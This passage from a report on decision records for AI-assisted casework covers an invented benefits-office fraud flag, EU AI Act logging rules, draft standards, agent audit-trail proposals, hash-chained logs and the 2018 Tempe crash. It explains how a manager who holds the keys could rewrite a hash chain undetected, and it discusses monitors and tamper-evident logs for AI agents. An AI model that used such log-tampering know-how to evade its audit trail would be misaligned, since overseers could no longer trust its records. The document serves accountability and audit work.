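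Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that a reader should be able to use a record to explain a decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. The record should therefore also state what the decision does not establish and where to contest it, two fields that are easy to forget. For example, the debt-recovery team should be able to see that a confirmed flag means only that a caseworker accepted it as grounds for stopping payments, not that the claimant committed fraud. Brandes also wants the decision-maker to complete the record when making the decision, because a reader cannot tell an account written later from a rationalisation.

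### One case, recorded twice

The following record, invented like the office, describes a stoppage caused by the mismatched wage record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Fraud model 3.2, in use since 1 February |
| Input | Claim 4471; wage record W-208, which matches the claimant's name but not the date of birth |
| Output and confidence | Flag for undeclared earnings; score 0.81 |
| Retrieved documents | Earnings guidance, current edition |
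| Screen and order | First the claim form and an earnings total of £1,940; then the flag and score. W-208 one click away throughout |
| Default | "Confirm" preselected |
| Reviewer | User 17, caseworker; trained on model 3.1 |
| First judgement | 10:41, before the flag appeared: "Eligible, but ask about the earnings" |
| Files opened | Claim form only |
| Time spent | 70 seconds before the flag appeared, 25 seconds after |
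| Action and reason | 10:42, confirmed; "Undeclared earnings", chosen from a menu |
| Caseload and target | 210 flags in a seven-hour shift; target of 200 |
| Override policy | Clearing a flag requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature; confirming requires neither |
| Effects | Payments stopped; flag copied to debt recovery |
| Limits and challenge | Does not establish fraud; claimant may ask a different caseworker to review |

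This record gives an investigator several leads to test, none of which would be available without it. The dates of birth did not match, so a sound model or matching service might have rejected the wage record. The caseworker could have opened W-208 but did not. They went from "eligible" to "confirm" within 25 seconds, when the only new information on the screen was the flag and the score. Managers had allowed two minutes per flag and made it harder to clear a flag than to confirm it.

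The thin record of the same case reads "Claim 4471: approved by user 17". A reader can't even be sure whether user 17 approved the claim or the flag. It cannot support any of these findings:

- **The model was at fault.** Nobody can identify the version that produced the flag or the data it received.
- **The caseworker was careless.** Nothing shows whether the wage record was available or whether they opened it.
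- **The flag changed the caseworker's mind.** There is no earlier judgement to compare with the final one.
- **The office made proper checking impractical.** The caseload, the target and the rules for clearing a flag are all missing.
- **The error was unavoidable.** An investigator cannot work out which precautions were open to anyone.

The thin record supports only the claim that somebody using account 17 made a difference to the outcome.

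*Brain API* (2026), which describes software for controlling what AI agents may do, reports a similar contrast. A full decision record answered all six questions that the study expected an auditor to ask, while a log containing one proposal and one verdict answered two. The same team wrote the questions and designed the full record, so its perfect score means little, but the log's failures are more informative. The log could not show which alternatives existed, which of them the system chose, or whether anyone could reproduce the choice.

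A complete record can still be false. Brandes tested automatic checks for missing or contradictory entries on records built for the purpose, and found that a false record in the right form passes them all. Hash chains and similar techniques can reveal later changes to an entry, but not errors that were there from the start. To find those, an investigator needs evidence from outside the record, such as a second log that the caseworker and their managers do not control.

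A log cannot show whether the caseworker really agreed with the decision. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out, in discussing AI in scientific peer review, that a trace can show where a judgement came from but not whether the reviewer took responsibility for it. A caseworker might open every file and still confirm the flag without thinking about it. To find out, an investigator would have to ask the caseworker to explain the decision.

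### Reconstructing who contributed

Using a single "decided by" field means assuming that one party made the decision. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption at a research facility in New York. One scientist directed a team of AI agents through three sessions of X-ray measurements, totalling more than 50 hours. A lead agent passed tasks to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The system kept complete transcripts, and a separate AI agent later used them to work out who had proposed, decided or corrected each action.

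Between 44% and 52% of decisions used another participant's idea or evidence, and 59% to 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. In one case, the scientist noticed that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid although the minimum step was set to 0.01 mm. The lead agent had confirmed the setting, but it was not taking effect, and a specialist agent corrected the code. A log of final actions would record that agent's repair but not that the scientist had spotted the problem.

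The reconstruction is less reliable for any single decision than for the totals. Two AI models from another company checked samples of the reconstructed chains of events and accepted 79% to 94% of them, while a human checker accepted 62% to 86%. When Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains that both models accepted, the share of decisions that drew on somebody else's input fell to between 37% and 46%. That is good enough to describe how a team works, but an inquiry into one claimant's case might depend on a chain that is wrong. The method also needs a written conversation, which a caseworker working alone at a screen doesn't produce, so the office has to collect the equivalent facts deliberately.

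Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, make a more ambitious case for records. They are concerned with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools, where harm can arise from a combination of parts that each passed its own safety check. They want records that allow people to measure each party's contribution, trace it to that party, and step in before the harm becomes irreversible. They define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

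contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had the party's decisions been neutralised)

Suppose that with "Confirm" preselected, payments would stop wrongly in nine out of ten cases like this one, and without it, in six out of ten. The manager who chose that default then has a contribution of 0.3, the difference between the two probabilities. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the default, so investigators have to estimate the second probability, for example by replay.

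Hu and colleagues judge the knowledge condition by what a reasonably informed person in each party's role would have foreseen, so a party cannot escape responsibility by keeping poor records. The office should therefore keep dated copies of the warnings, accuracy reports and complaints each party received. If the provider warned managers in January that the matching service confused people with the same name, that warning may matter more than anything in the caseworker's log.

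Hu and colleagues' experiments only partly support their proposal. They trained software monitors to predict from an agent's early steps whether it would fail, and on four sets of test tasks the monitors did much better than chance. They treat this as evidence that causal contributions can be estimated while a system is running, but something that predicts a failure need not cause it. For example, a rise in phone calls from claimants might predict wrongful stoppages very well without causing any. The claim that provenance is the only viable basis for assigning responsibility is also too strong, since courts relied on witnesses, contracts and letters long before software logs existed.

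They answer the objection that such records are expensive and favour large companies by arguing that lack of trust is the main obstacle to adopting agentic AI, and that records would help build trust. This may persuade a company that wants to sell AI agents, but it does little for a caseworker who has two minutes per flag and would have to spend some of that time filling in fields.

### What logging does to staff and claimants

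Organisations can easily use records made for inquiries to monitor staff. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. Forty-seven said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people making mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit.

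In the same survey, 58 respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. Some employees became more careful. However, the researchers recruited people with software development experience, most of whom had been in their roles for five years or less. Caseworkers whose every click is recorded might be less positive.

Surveillance can also make the evidence less reliable. If managers rank caseworkers by time per flag, a caseworker who knows that 25 seconds looks careless can leave the file open and wait. Logged review times then rise without the reviews becoming more thorough, and an honest colleague who works quickly looks worse by comparison. Timing data is most useful for showing that a caseworker didn't read the whole file. Nobody reads 12 pages in 25 seconds, but keeping the file open for four minutes proves very little.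 An office could keep timing data out of routine appraisals and release it only for an inquiry into a particular case. Such an inquiry may still find that a caseworker was careless, so the office should tell staff in advance when the records could count against them.

Written reasons have a similar weakness. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and a stricter reading raised the number to 24. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grading, so the exact figures are uncertain. A caseworker who writes "undeclared earnings" as a reason only repeats the flag. Asking which document the caseworker relied on would produce a more useful answer, because an investigator can compare it with the files the caseworker opened. The office should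 ask this for confirmed flags as well as cleared ones, because if only cleared flags require it, the extra work will discourage caseworkers from disagreeing with the model.

A full record also creates a privacy risk for claimants because it can hold details of their wages, health and family. Cobbe and colleagues warn that records made for review may interest law enforcement and surveillance programmes. Data protection principles generally require organisations to collect only the data they need for a given purpose and to delete it afterwards. The office can reduce the risk by having records refer to a fixed version of each document instead of copying it. But if the office deletes records before the deadline for complaints, claimants may not have them when they need them. Some logging laws also set minimum retention periods.

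Storage is a smaller problem for an office that mostly records text, but video of every caseworker's screen would take up a lot of space and capture much that nobody needs. The office could instead save each version of the screen layout once and link it to the data displayed for each claim. This also makes the record easier to use. Cobbe and colleagues note that reviewers with too much material may be unable to find what matters.

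### First judgements on a random sample

The judgement a staff member enters before seeing the model's output is probably the most useful field for detecting the model's influence, and the hardest to collect. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose that accountants record an independent estimate, see the model's output with its sources, answer questions that check the evidence, and then sign a conclusion. A reader of the record can then see whether the estimate changed and why.

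They have not tested the procedure on accountants and point out that it could backfire. People may cling to a mistaken first estimate, and compulsory checks take time and can become a formality. Requiring a first judgement on all 210 flags a day would make the checks slow and likely to be done without thought.

Recording first judgements for only a random sample of claims avoids most of the extra work. If the office sampled one claim in 20, each caseworker would enter ten or eleven first judgements a day, which would take about ten minutes at a minute each. A random sample also represents the whole caseload, unlike claims that a supervisor picks or a claimant complains about. Once the office has established which claimants were eligible, it can estimate how often a flag turns a correct judgement into a wrong one. It can also compare final decisions on sampled claims with those on the rest.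 If caseworkers clear noticeably more flags on the sampled claims, recording a first judgement is changing their decisions, and the sample no longer shows how they normally work.

The sample record displays the earnings total before the flag. If the two appeared together, a caseworker who changed their mind might be responding sensibly to the total as new evidence. In an office where caseworkers receive only flagged claims, they know the model's output as soon as a claim arrives. To prevent this, the office would have to mix in some claims that the model did not flag. This would add work, but it would also uncover some of the fraud that the model misses.

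However, 19 out of 20 disputed claims will fall outside the sample. For those, the office can report how often flags mislead its caseworkers on similar claims, which is good evidence about the arrangement but weak evidence about what one caseworker would have decided on a particular claim. The office could include more of the claims that people later dispute by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm, such as when a claimant would lose all their income. It would then need to record the sampling rate for each type of claim so that it could still calculate accurate figures for the whole caseload.

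## Logging laws and technical standards

The sample record of claim 4471 contains far more about the caseworker than the European Union's AI Act would require if the benefits office were in an EU country. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets detailed duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *EU Official Journal publishes Digital Omnibus on AI, amending AI Act* (Cuatrecasas, 2026), a law firm's summary, lists access to essential services among the high-risk fields, so a model that helps to decide whether somebody keeps their benefits would almost certainly qualify.

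### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for these logs: identifying situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor it in operation. The list does not include establishing who was responsible for a particular decision. A log of the model's versions, inputs, scores and errors could arguably serve all three purposes without any record of the caseworker.

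Article 12 of the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act does not expressly require a record of who verified a result for any other type of system. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The minimum log contents do not include what the two people looked at or whether they disagreed at first.

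The provider of a fraud model may still decide that overrides are relevant to monitoring and log them. But the choice is largely the provider's, and the provider has little reason to collect evidence about how the office treats its staff.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*; European Commission, *Article 26*). The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Six months looks too short for a benefits office, because a claimant might learn only after eight months that the office had copied a wrongful flag to debt recovery.

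The retention duty covers only logs that the AI system generates, and this gap could matter more than the length of the retention period. If the office records the caseworker's clicks in a separate case system, those records may not count as the AI system's logs. On a literal reading, the office could keep the model's log for six months, delete the click records after one month, and still comply with Article 26.

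Article 14 contains most of the rules on human oversight and governs how the provider designs the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system and to "remain aware" of automation bias. The last requirement is weak because a warning in the training slides might satisfy it, and a caseworker who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong flag.

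Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The benefits office appears open to challenge on training and authority. It trained user 17 on model 3.1 but not on 3.2, and a caseworker who needs a supervisor's signature to clear a flag arguably lacks the authority to override the model. The workload is harder to challenge, because Article 26 sets no limit on caseloads and preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The office could therefore argue that allowing two minutes per flag was a management decision.

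The deployer must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. In the case of the mismatched wage record, the managers would therefore need to know whether the office controlled the matching service.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which the Act classes as high-risk because of how they are used, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which sets out the regulation's amendments, contains no changes to the text of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

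Systems already in use have more time to comply. If the office introduces its fraud model before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the model's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The office might therefore run the same model without Article 12 logs for more than three and a half years from now. An update could end this grace period early, so the office and the provider would have to decide whether each new version changed the design significantly.

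A weaker duty, on AI literacy, already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 the Act has specified that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding in any individual. A caseworker's misunderstanding of the fraud score would not by itself prove a breach. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Article 26, and these may clarify what authority and support a reviewer needs.

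Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. As Cuatrecasas explains, Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

### The draft standards

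Standards matter here because Article 12 is so general. If a provider follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. An office that wants more than the legal minimum can also cite a standard in its contract with the provider.

Three draft standards are relevant to joint decisions. ISO/IEC 24970 is international and covers logging in AI systems. The European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it to cover the AI Act's logging rules, and prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft.

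ISO/IEC 24970, the standard on AI system logging, appears to be unpublished as of 5 December 2026. The German standards body DIN still listed it as a project in mid-November on its page *Artificial intelligence*, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft. The catalogue entry for the European version gives a publication date of June 2027, less than six months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

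An earlier draft of the international standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), allows organisations to log much of what an inquiry would want. It gives a "user override event" as an example of something to log, and its examples of decisions include a human approving a transaction. Log entries can also be screenshots, which would show what was on the caseworker's screen. But the draft does not require any of these records. Its binding part requires organisations to select events according to risk, so a provider that considers only the risk of software failure could leave out the reviewer's actions.

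*EU AI Act* (VDE, 2025), a German engineering association's summary of the same draft, describes three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by the people overseeing the system. Logs should include user IDs "where privacy permits". This qualification protects staff, but a provider could also use it to justify omitting the reviewer's identity. Recording a role or pseudonym would usually be better, provided that the office can link it to a person during an inquiry.

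The European logging draft follows the Act's distinction closely. The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (May 2026) lists a clause on "natural persons involved in review", but only under remote biometric identification. A caseworker's overrides more likely belong under another clause, which covers events that help the deployer to monitor the system. The draft is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, rather than deployers that only use somebody else's system.

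The draft on human oversight, which DIN published in August 2026, comes closer to the concerns of an inquiry. The contents page of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists these clauses:

- 5.2.5, on overload and conflict
- 5.5.2, on testing for automation bias
- 5.7.2, 5.7.3 and 5.7.4, on the functions disregard, override and reverse
- 5.8.3, on the independence of manual reviewers, which applies to remote biometric identification

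The clause on testing for automation bias goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness of it. Both clauses on automation bias fit on a single page, so the standard is unlikely to prescribe an elaborate test. The heading on independence falls under the two-person check for biometric matches, and nothing on the contents page extends it to a caseworker who sees the flag on first opening a claim.

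The separate clauses on disregard, override and reverse draw a distinction that matters for records. In the ordinary sense of the words, a caseworker disregards the flag by deciding the claim on other evidence, overrides it by clearing it, and reverses it by restoring payments that have already stopped. Clearing a flag and restoring payments both leave an obvious trace, but disregarding the flag may leave none. A caseworker who ignored it, studied the wage record and then confirmed the flag for their own reasons would make the same click as one who simply followed the model, so only a fuller record can distinguish them.

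### Encoding the decision in PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance, in 2013. It lets several organisations describe their parts of a decision in the same terms, so that an investigator can join their records. It does not require anyone to keep records.

PROV has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a document, a dataset or a decision. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The table describes the stoppage on claim 4471 in these terms.

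| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Claim 4471; wage record W-208 | Link between the two | Matching service |
| Scoring | Claim 4471; W-208 | Flag with a score of 0.81 | Fraud model 3.2 |
| First look, before the flag appeared | Claim form; earnings total | First judgement, "Eligible, but ask about the earnings" | User 17 |
| Confirmation | Flag and score | Order to stop payments | User 17 |

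An investigator can read upwards from the stop order and trace the harm to the flag, then to W-208, then to the matching service. Recording the caseworker's work as two activities also preserves the change of mind, which would be lost in a single activity called "review".

PROV can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another. User 17 acted on behalf of the office, which makes the office partly responsible for what user 17 did. It is harder to say on whose behalf the model acted. The office might record that it was the provider, while the provider might record that it was the office. Either entry would look like routine data entry but take a position on responsibility, so an inquiry should treat it as a claim to check. PROV uses "responsibility" loosely enough to include software, so listing the model as an agent implies only causal responsibility.

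PROV describes what happened and has no standard relation for evidence that was available but not used. The caseworker could have opened W-208 with one click at any point but never did, so the table omits it from the confirmation. An investigator can't tell from this omission alone whether the caseworker ignored the record or the office failed to log that they had opened it. To show that W-208 was available, the office would have to add a list of everything that was available on the screen.

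In PROV, "used" also does not mean "was influenced by" in the sense an inquiry needs. The confirmation used the flag, but the caseworker might have confirmed without it. Workload is easier to represent, because PROV can attach a plan to an activity, meaning the steps an agent intended to follow. The office could attach its manual and the target of 200 flags, then compare them with the recorded times.

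### Two proposals for logging AI agents

Engineers have also proposed log formats for AI agents through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The two described here are individual drafts, so neither is an established standard. An individual draft has no IETF endorsement and expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

The more detailed of the two is the format in *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), whose second version appeared in August. Every record must include the time of the event, the agent and software version that acted, the type of action, and its outcome. An optional "human_override" field holds a pseudonym or role for the person who intervened, their reason, and what the agent would otherwise have done.

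That field is useful when a caseworker clears a flag, but the format fills it in only when a human intervenes or overrides. It would be empty for claim 4471, where the wrongful stoppage began when a caseworker confirmed a flag. A separate "escalation" record could show that the system had passed the claim to user 17, but its listed fields do not include the person's answer. An office that used the format without changes would have better records of the times caseworkers disagreed with the model than of the times they may have deferred to it too readily.

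The format also forbids storing the raw input and output in the log. The log holds hashes instead, which are short codes calculated from the data. If the office still has the wage record, it can use the hash to check that this is the version the system received, but it cannot reconstruct the record from the hash. This protects claimants' privacy, though the office cannot use the log to replay a decision unless it keeps the data elsewhere.

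The format's rule on timing is more helpful. It requires a record of the authorisation before a high-risk system changes anything outside itself, for example by writing to a database. A second record should then give the outcome. If payments were wrongly stopped, these records would help to show whether the system had authorised the stop before the payments ended or the record appeared only later.

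An office should not rely on Sharif's mapping of the format to several laws and standards. The August version still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Act fully applies, although the EU had already postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life cycles and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, but both are about logging.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) starts from a problem closer to the one facing the benefits office. In its example, a user asks an AI agent for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The request went through three agents, belonging to the user, a booking agency and an airline, and the user cannot tell which was at fault. Ordinary logs might record the purchase but not link it to the user's request.

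In their architecture, each party records its own behaviour, and shared identifiers link the records. The architecture explicitly requires that the parties be able to audit human approvals and confirmations, so the caseworker's click on "confirm" would belong in the trail as much as a click on "clear". It also separates the audit store from the agent, because an agent that keeps its own records cannot by itself prove to an outsider what it did. The parties can run their own stores, but an investigator then has to trust them more.

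The main attraction for the office would be that managers could follow W-208 across organisations without asking each one to search its logs by name and date.

Both proposals are designed for software that acts with some independence. Sharif defines an agent as a system that uses a large language model to decide and act with little or no human intervention, so a model that only produces fraud scores does not qualify. The proposals would better suit an office that introduced an AI agent to gather evidence and prepare each claim for a caseworker.

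### What the deployer has to add

Professional advice to deployers goes beyond the Act's list of logs. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what should make them intervene and where they can escalate a case. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record overrides and analyse patterns of disagreement. This is sensible, but an office that analyses only overrides will miss cases in which a caseworker should have disagreed but did not.

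The office should agree on the extra fields before it buys the system, because the provider may control the screen and the model's log and has much less reason to change either once the contract is signed. The table shows which questions about the reviewer each law, standard or proposal would help answer. "Possible" means the format can record the answer but does not require it.

| Question | AI Act | Draft standards | PROV | IETF drafts | What the deployer adds |
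|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the output? | Required only for remote biometric identification | ISO/IEC 24970: user ID where privacy permits | Possible | Agent Audit Trail: optional, for interventions; audit architecture: identifies who acted | ID or role for every decision |
| Did they confirm it? | No express logging duty | ISO/IEC 24970: possible | Possible | Audit architecture: covers approvals | Confirmations, in as much detail as overrides |
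| Did they override it? | Requires the ability, not expressly a log | ISO/IEC 24970: possible; prEN 18229-3: clause on the function | Possible | Agent Audit Trail: optional field, with reason | The document they relied on |
| What did the screen show? | No express logging duty | ISO/IEC 24970: screenshots possible | Possible | Agent Audit Trail: hashes only | Screen version, order of items and default |
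| What did they think before seeing the output? | No express logging duty | No clause specifically on this | Possible | Agent Audit Trail: no field | First judgement on a random sample |
| Did they have enough time and authority? | Requires authority and support, but no log of either | prEN 18229-3: clause on overload | Possible, as part of a plan | Agent Audit Trail: no field | Caseload, targets and override policy |
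| Does the system encourage automation bias? | Requires awareness only | prEN 18229-3: clause on testing | Can link to test results | Agent Audit Trail: no field | Results of tests on its own staff |

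## Protecting the record and reconstructing the sequence of events

A deployer that adds these fields holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. In the benefits office, the managers who set the target of 200 flags also control the system that stores this evidence, and the people who administer the log work for them. Those managers will look worse if an inquiry finds that the target made proper checks impossible. The provider is in a similar position with the model's log.

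Whoever holds the records can mislead an inquiry without forging anything. An office could let click records expire on schedule, or hand over records of the caseworker's actions promptly and the workload figures late. In a Florida lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla said it could not find data that an expert for the victims' side later recovered from the car. The caseworker has just as strong an interest in what the log contains, but usually cannot change it.

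A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes or deletions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of a log on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without trace. At the second, the log is append-only, so it accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. At the third, hashes link the entries. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

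### A chain of three records

Changing one character of a record completely changes its hash, the short code calculated from it, and nobody can in practice find different data that gives the same hash. In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Three records about claim 4471 might look like this, with made-up hashes of four characters. (SHA-256, a common method, produces 64.)

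| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41:48, user 17 enters "Eligible, but ask about the earnings" | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:41:50, screen displays flag, score 0.81, "Confirm" preselected | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 10:42:15, user 17 confirms flag | b940 | 2fd8 |

The software calculates each record's own hash from its contents and the previous hash together:

hash 2 = H(contents of record 2, hash 1)

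hash 3 = H(contents of record 3, hash 2)

Suppose a manager later changes record 2 to read "no default", to hide that the screen favoured confirming. The hash of record 2 is now 51ac, but record 3 still contains the old hash, b940. An investigator who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting record 1 would also break the chain, because record 2 would refer to a record that no longer exists.

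A manager with full control of the system can get around this by putting 51ac into record 3 and recalculating its hash, which becomes, say, e067. The chain is then consistent again, and only somebody who had kept the old final hash, 2fd8, could detect the change. Deleting the last record is even easier because no other record refers to it.

If the software had logged "no default" from the start while the screen preselected "Confirm", the chain would protect the false entry just as well as a true one. An intact chain also does not prove that the log is complete, because an event that nobody logged leaves no break. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log cannot certify that nobody altered it before the signature. If the office signed March's log in June, an investigator would still have to ask who could have edited it before then.

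### Signatures, outside copies and separate custody

The office signs a record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This guards against tampering by people who lack the secret key, such as an intruder or a clerk with access to the database. It also makes it hard for the office to disown a record later. But a manager who controls the secret key can edit a record and sign it again.

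Keeping copies of the hash outside the office guards against tampering by the keyholder. The office could send the latest hash to a public auditor every evening. If anyone then rewrote an earlier record, that evening's hash would no longer match the auditor's copy. The hash discloses practically nothing about claimants, so privacy is no reason to refuse. With daily copies, the office would still have several hours to rewrite the record of a stoppage made at 10:42, and hourly copies would shorten that time. Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit architecture includes a more formal version of this, a transparency log that issues receipts so that nobody can plausibly deny later that a record existed.

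If the office deleted the whole log, however, the auditor could prove that records were missing but not what they had contained. Separate custody, in which another organisation stores the full records, guards against deletion and selective disclosure, but it gives one more organisation details of claimants' wages and health. The custodian also has to be independent in practice, which a contractor may not be if it depends on the office to renew its contract.

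A second, independent log is still needed to detect entries that were false from the start. If the provider's log and the office's log both show that the flag appeared on the screen at the same moment, that time is false only if both logs are wrong in the same way.

Delay is a poor reason to leave records unprotected. Nian and colleagues report on software that checks an AI agent's actions before they run, then chains and signs the records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action over 1,000 actions. They tested their own tool, so the figure may be favorable, but even a delay a hundred times longer would be under a second and would hardly matter to a caseworker who spends 95 seconds on a claim. Of the existing approaches they reviewed, only two had any tamper-evident protection.

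### The first days after a harm

When a claimant complains, the office should first suspend automatic deletion, copy the logs, and give a hash of the copy to somebody outside the inquiry. The copy needs to include the workload settings and the other claims handled that day, because preserving only one user's actions on the disputed claim would narrow the inquiry to that user. The provider should preserve the model itself, with its settings and any documents it retrieved, because a version number is of little use if the provider deletes the files needed to run that version.

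It is easy to make mistakes when reconstructing what the screen showed. Opening the claim today would show the current layout and perhaps a corrected wage record. The office has to combine the layout in use at the time with the data the system held then, and view the result on a monitor of the same size as the original, because an item that required scrolling was not immediately visible.

Investigators should take staff accounts before showing anyone the log. A caseworker who has just read that they spent 25 seconds on a flag will tend to fit their memory to that figure, so their account is no longer independent evidence. The investigator can then show them the log and take a second statement. A difference between the log and the first account is not evidence of lying, particularly from somebody who handled 210 flags that day. "I don't remember this claim" is an acceptable answer and belongs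 in the file. Managers should give their accounts in the same order, so that the caseworker's memory is not the only one tested.

Times from different systems' logs also need to be converted to a common clock. Suppose the provider's server sent the flag at 10:41:10 by its own clock, and the office's system displayed it at 10:41:50. If other tests show that delivery takes well under a second, the office's clock is about 40 seconds ahead. Suppose the provider's log also shows that a warning, "check date of birth", reached the screen at 10:42:05 by the provider's clock. The caseworker confirmed at 10:42:15 by the office's clock, so the unconverted times make it look as if they ignored a warning that had been on screen for ten seconds. By the office's clock, the warning arrived at about 10:42:45, half a minute after they confirmed. A second event recorded in both logs would show whether the gap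 between the clocks was stable.

The timeline should mark its gaps. For example, an entry should read "The log contains no opening of W-208" rather than "user 17 did not open W-208", because the system may not have logged an opening. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need markers for the start and end of each stage to resolve such doubts. They also allow three results when checking a record against a rule: compliance, violation, or not enough information to tell. A single field missing from the log's design can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

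Investigators can sometimes fill a gap from other material. The same paper describes a method that hides a statistical signal in the text AI agents write, so that somebody with the key can later tell which agent wrote which part. In tests on teams of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (the small units of text that models process) to the right agent. With every agent's identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%. Somebody also has to switch the signal on beforehand, and it would not help establish what a caseworker saw.

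Finally, the timeline should be worded neutrally. It can include "10:42:15, user 17 confirmed the flag", with the source and margin of error. It should leave out "User 17 failed to check the wage record", because "failed" assumes that the caseworker had a duty to check the record and a fair chance to do so. Those questions belong in the analysis, and readers who have already seen an answer in the timeline will find it hard to consider them afresh.

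### The Tempe crash, second by second

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) followed much of this method after the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) keeps the factual account and the analysis in separate chapters. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when Elaine Herzberg began to push a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk. The table combines the system's data with video of the operator.

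| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
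| 2.6 | Reclassified as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; system begins a one-second suppression of braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
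| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

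Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave the operator no alert. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if braking within a set limit could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to lessen the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds, or about 12 feet of travel, before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

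The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. The operator had put a phone there, out of the camera's view, so the footage shows where the operator looked but not what was on the phone. Fortune (2019) reported that the phone was showing a video.

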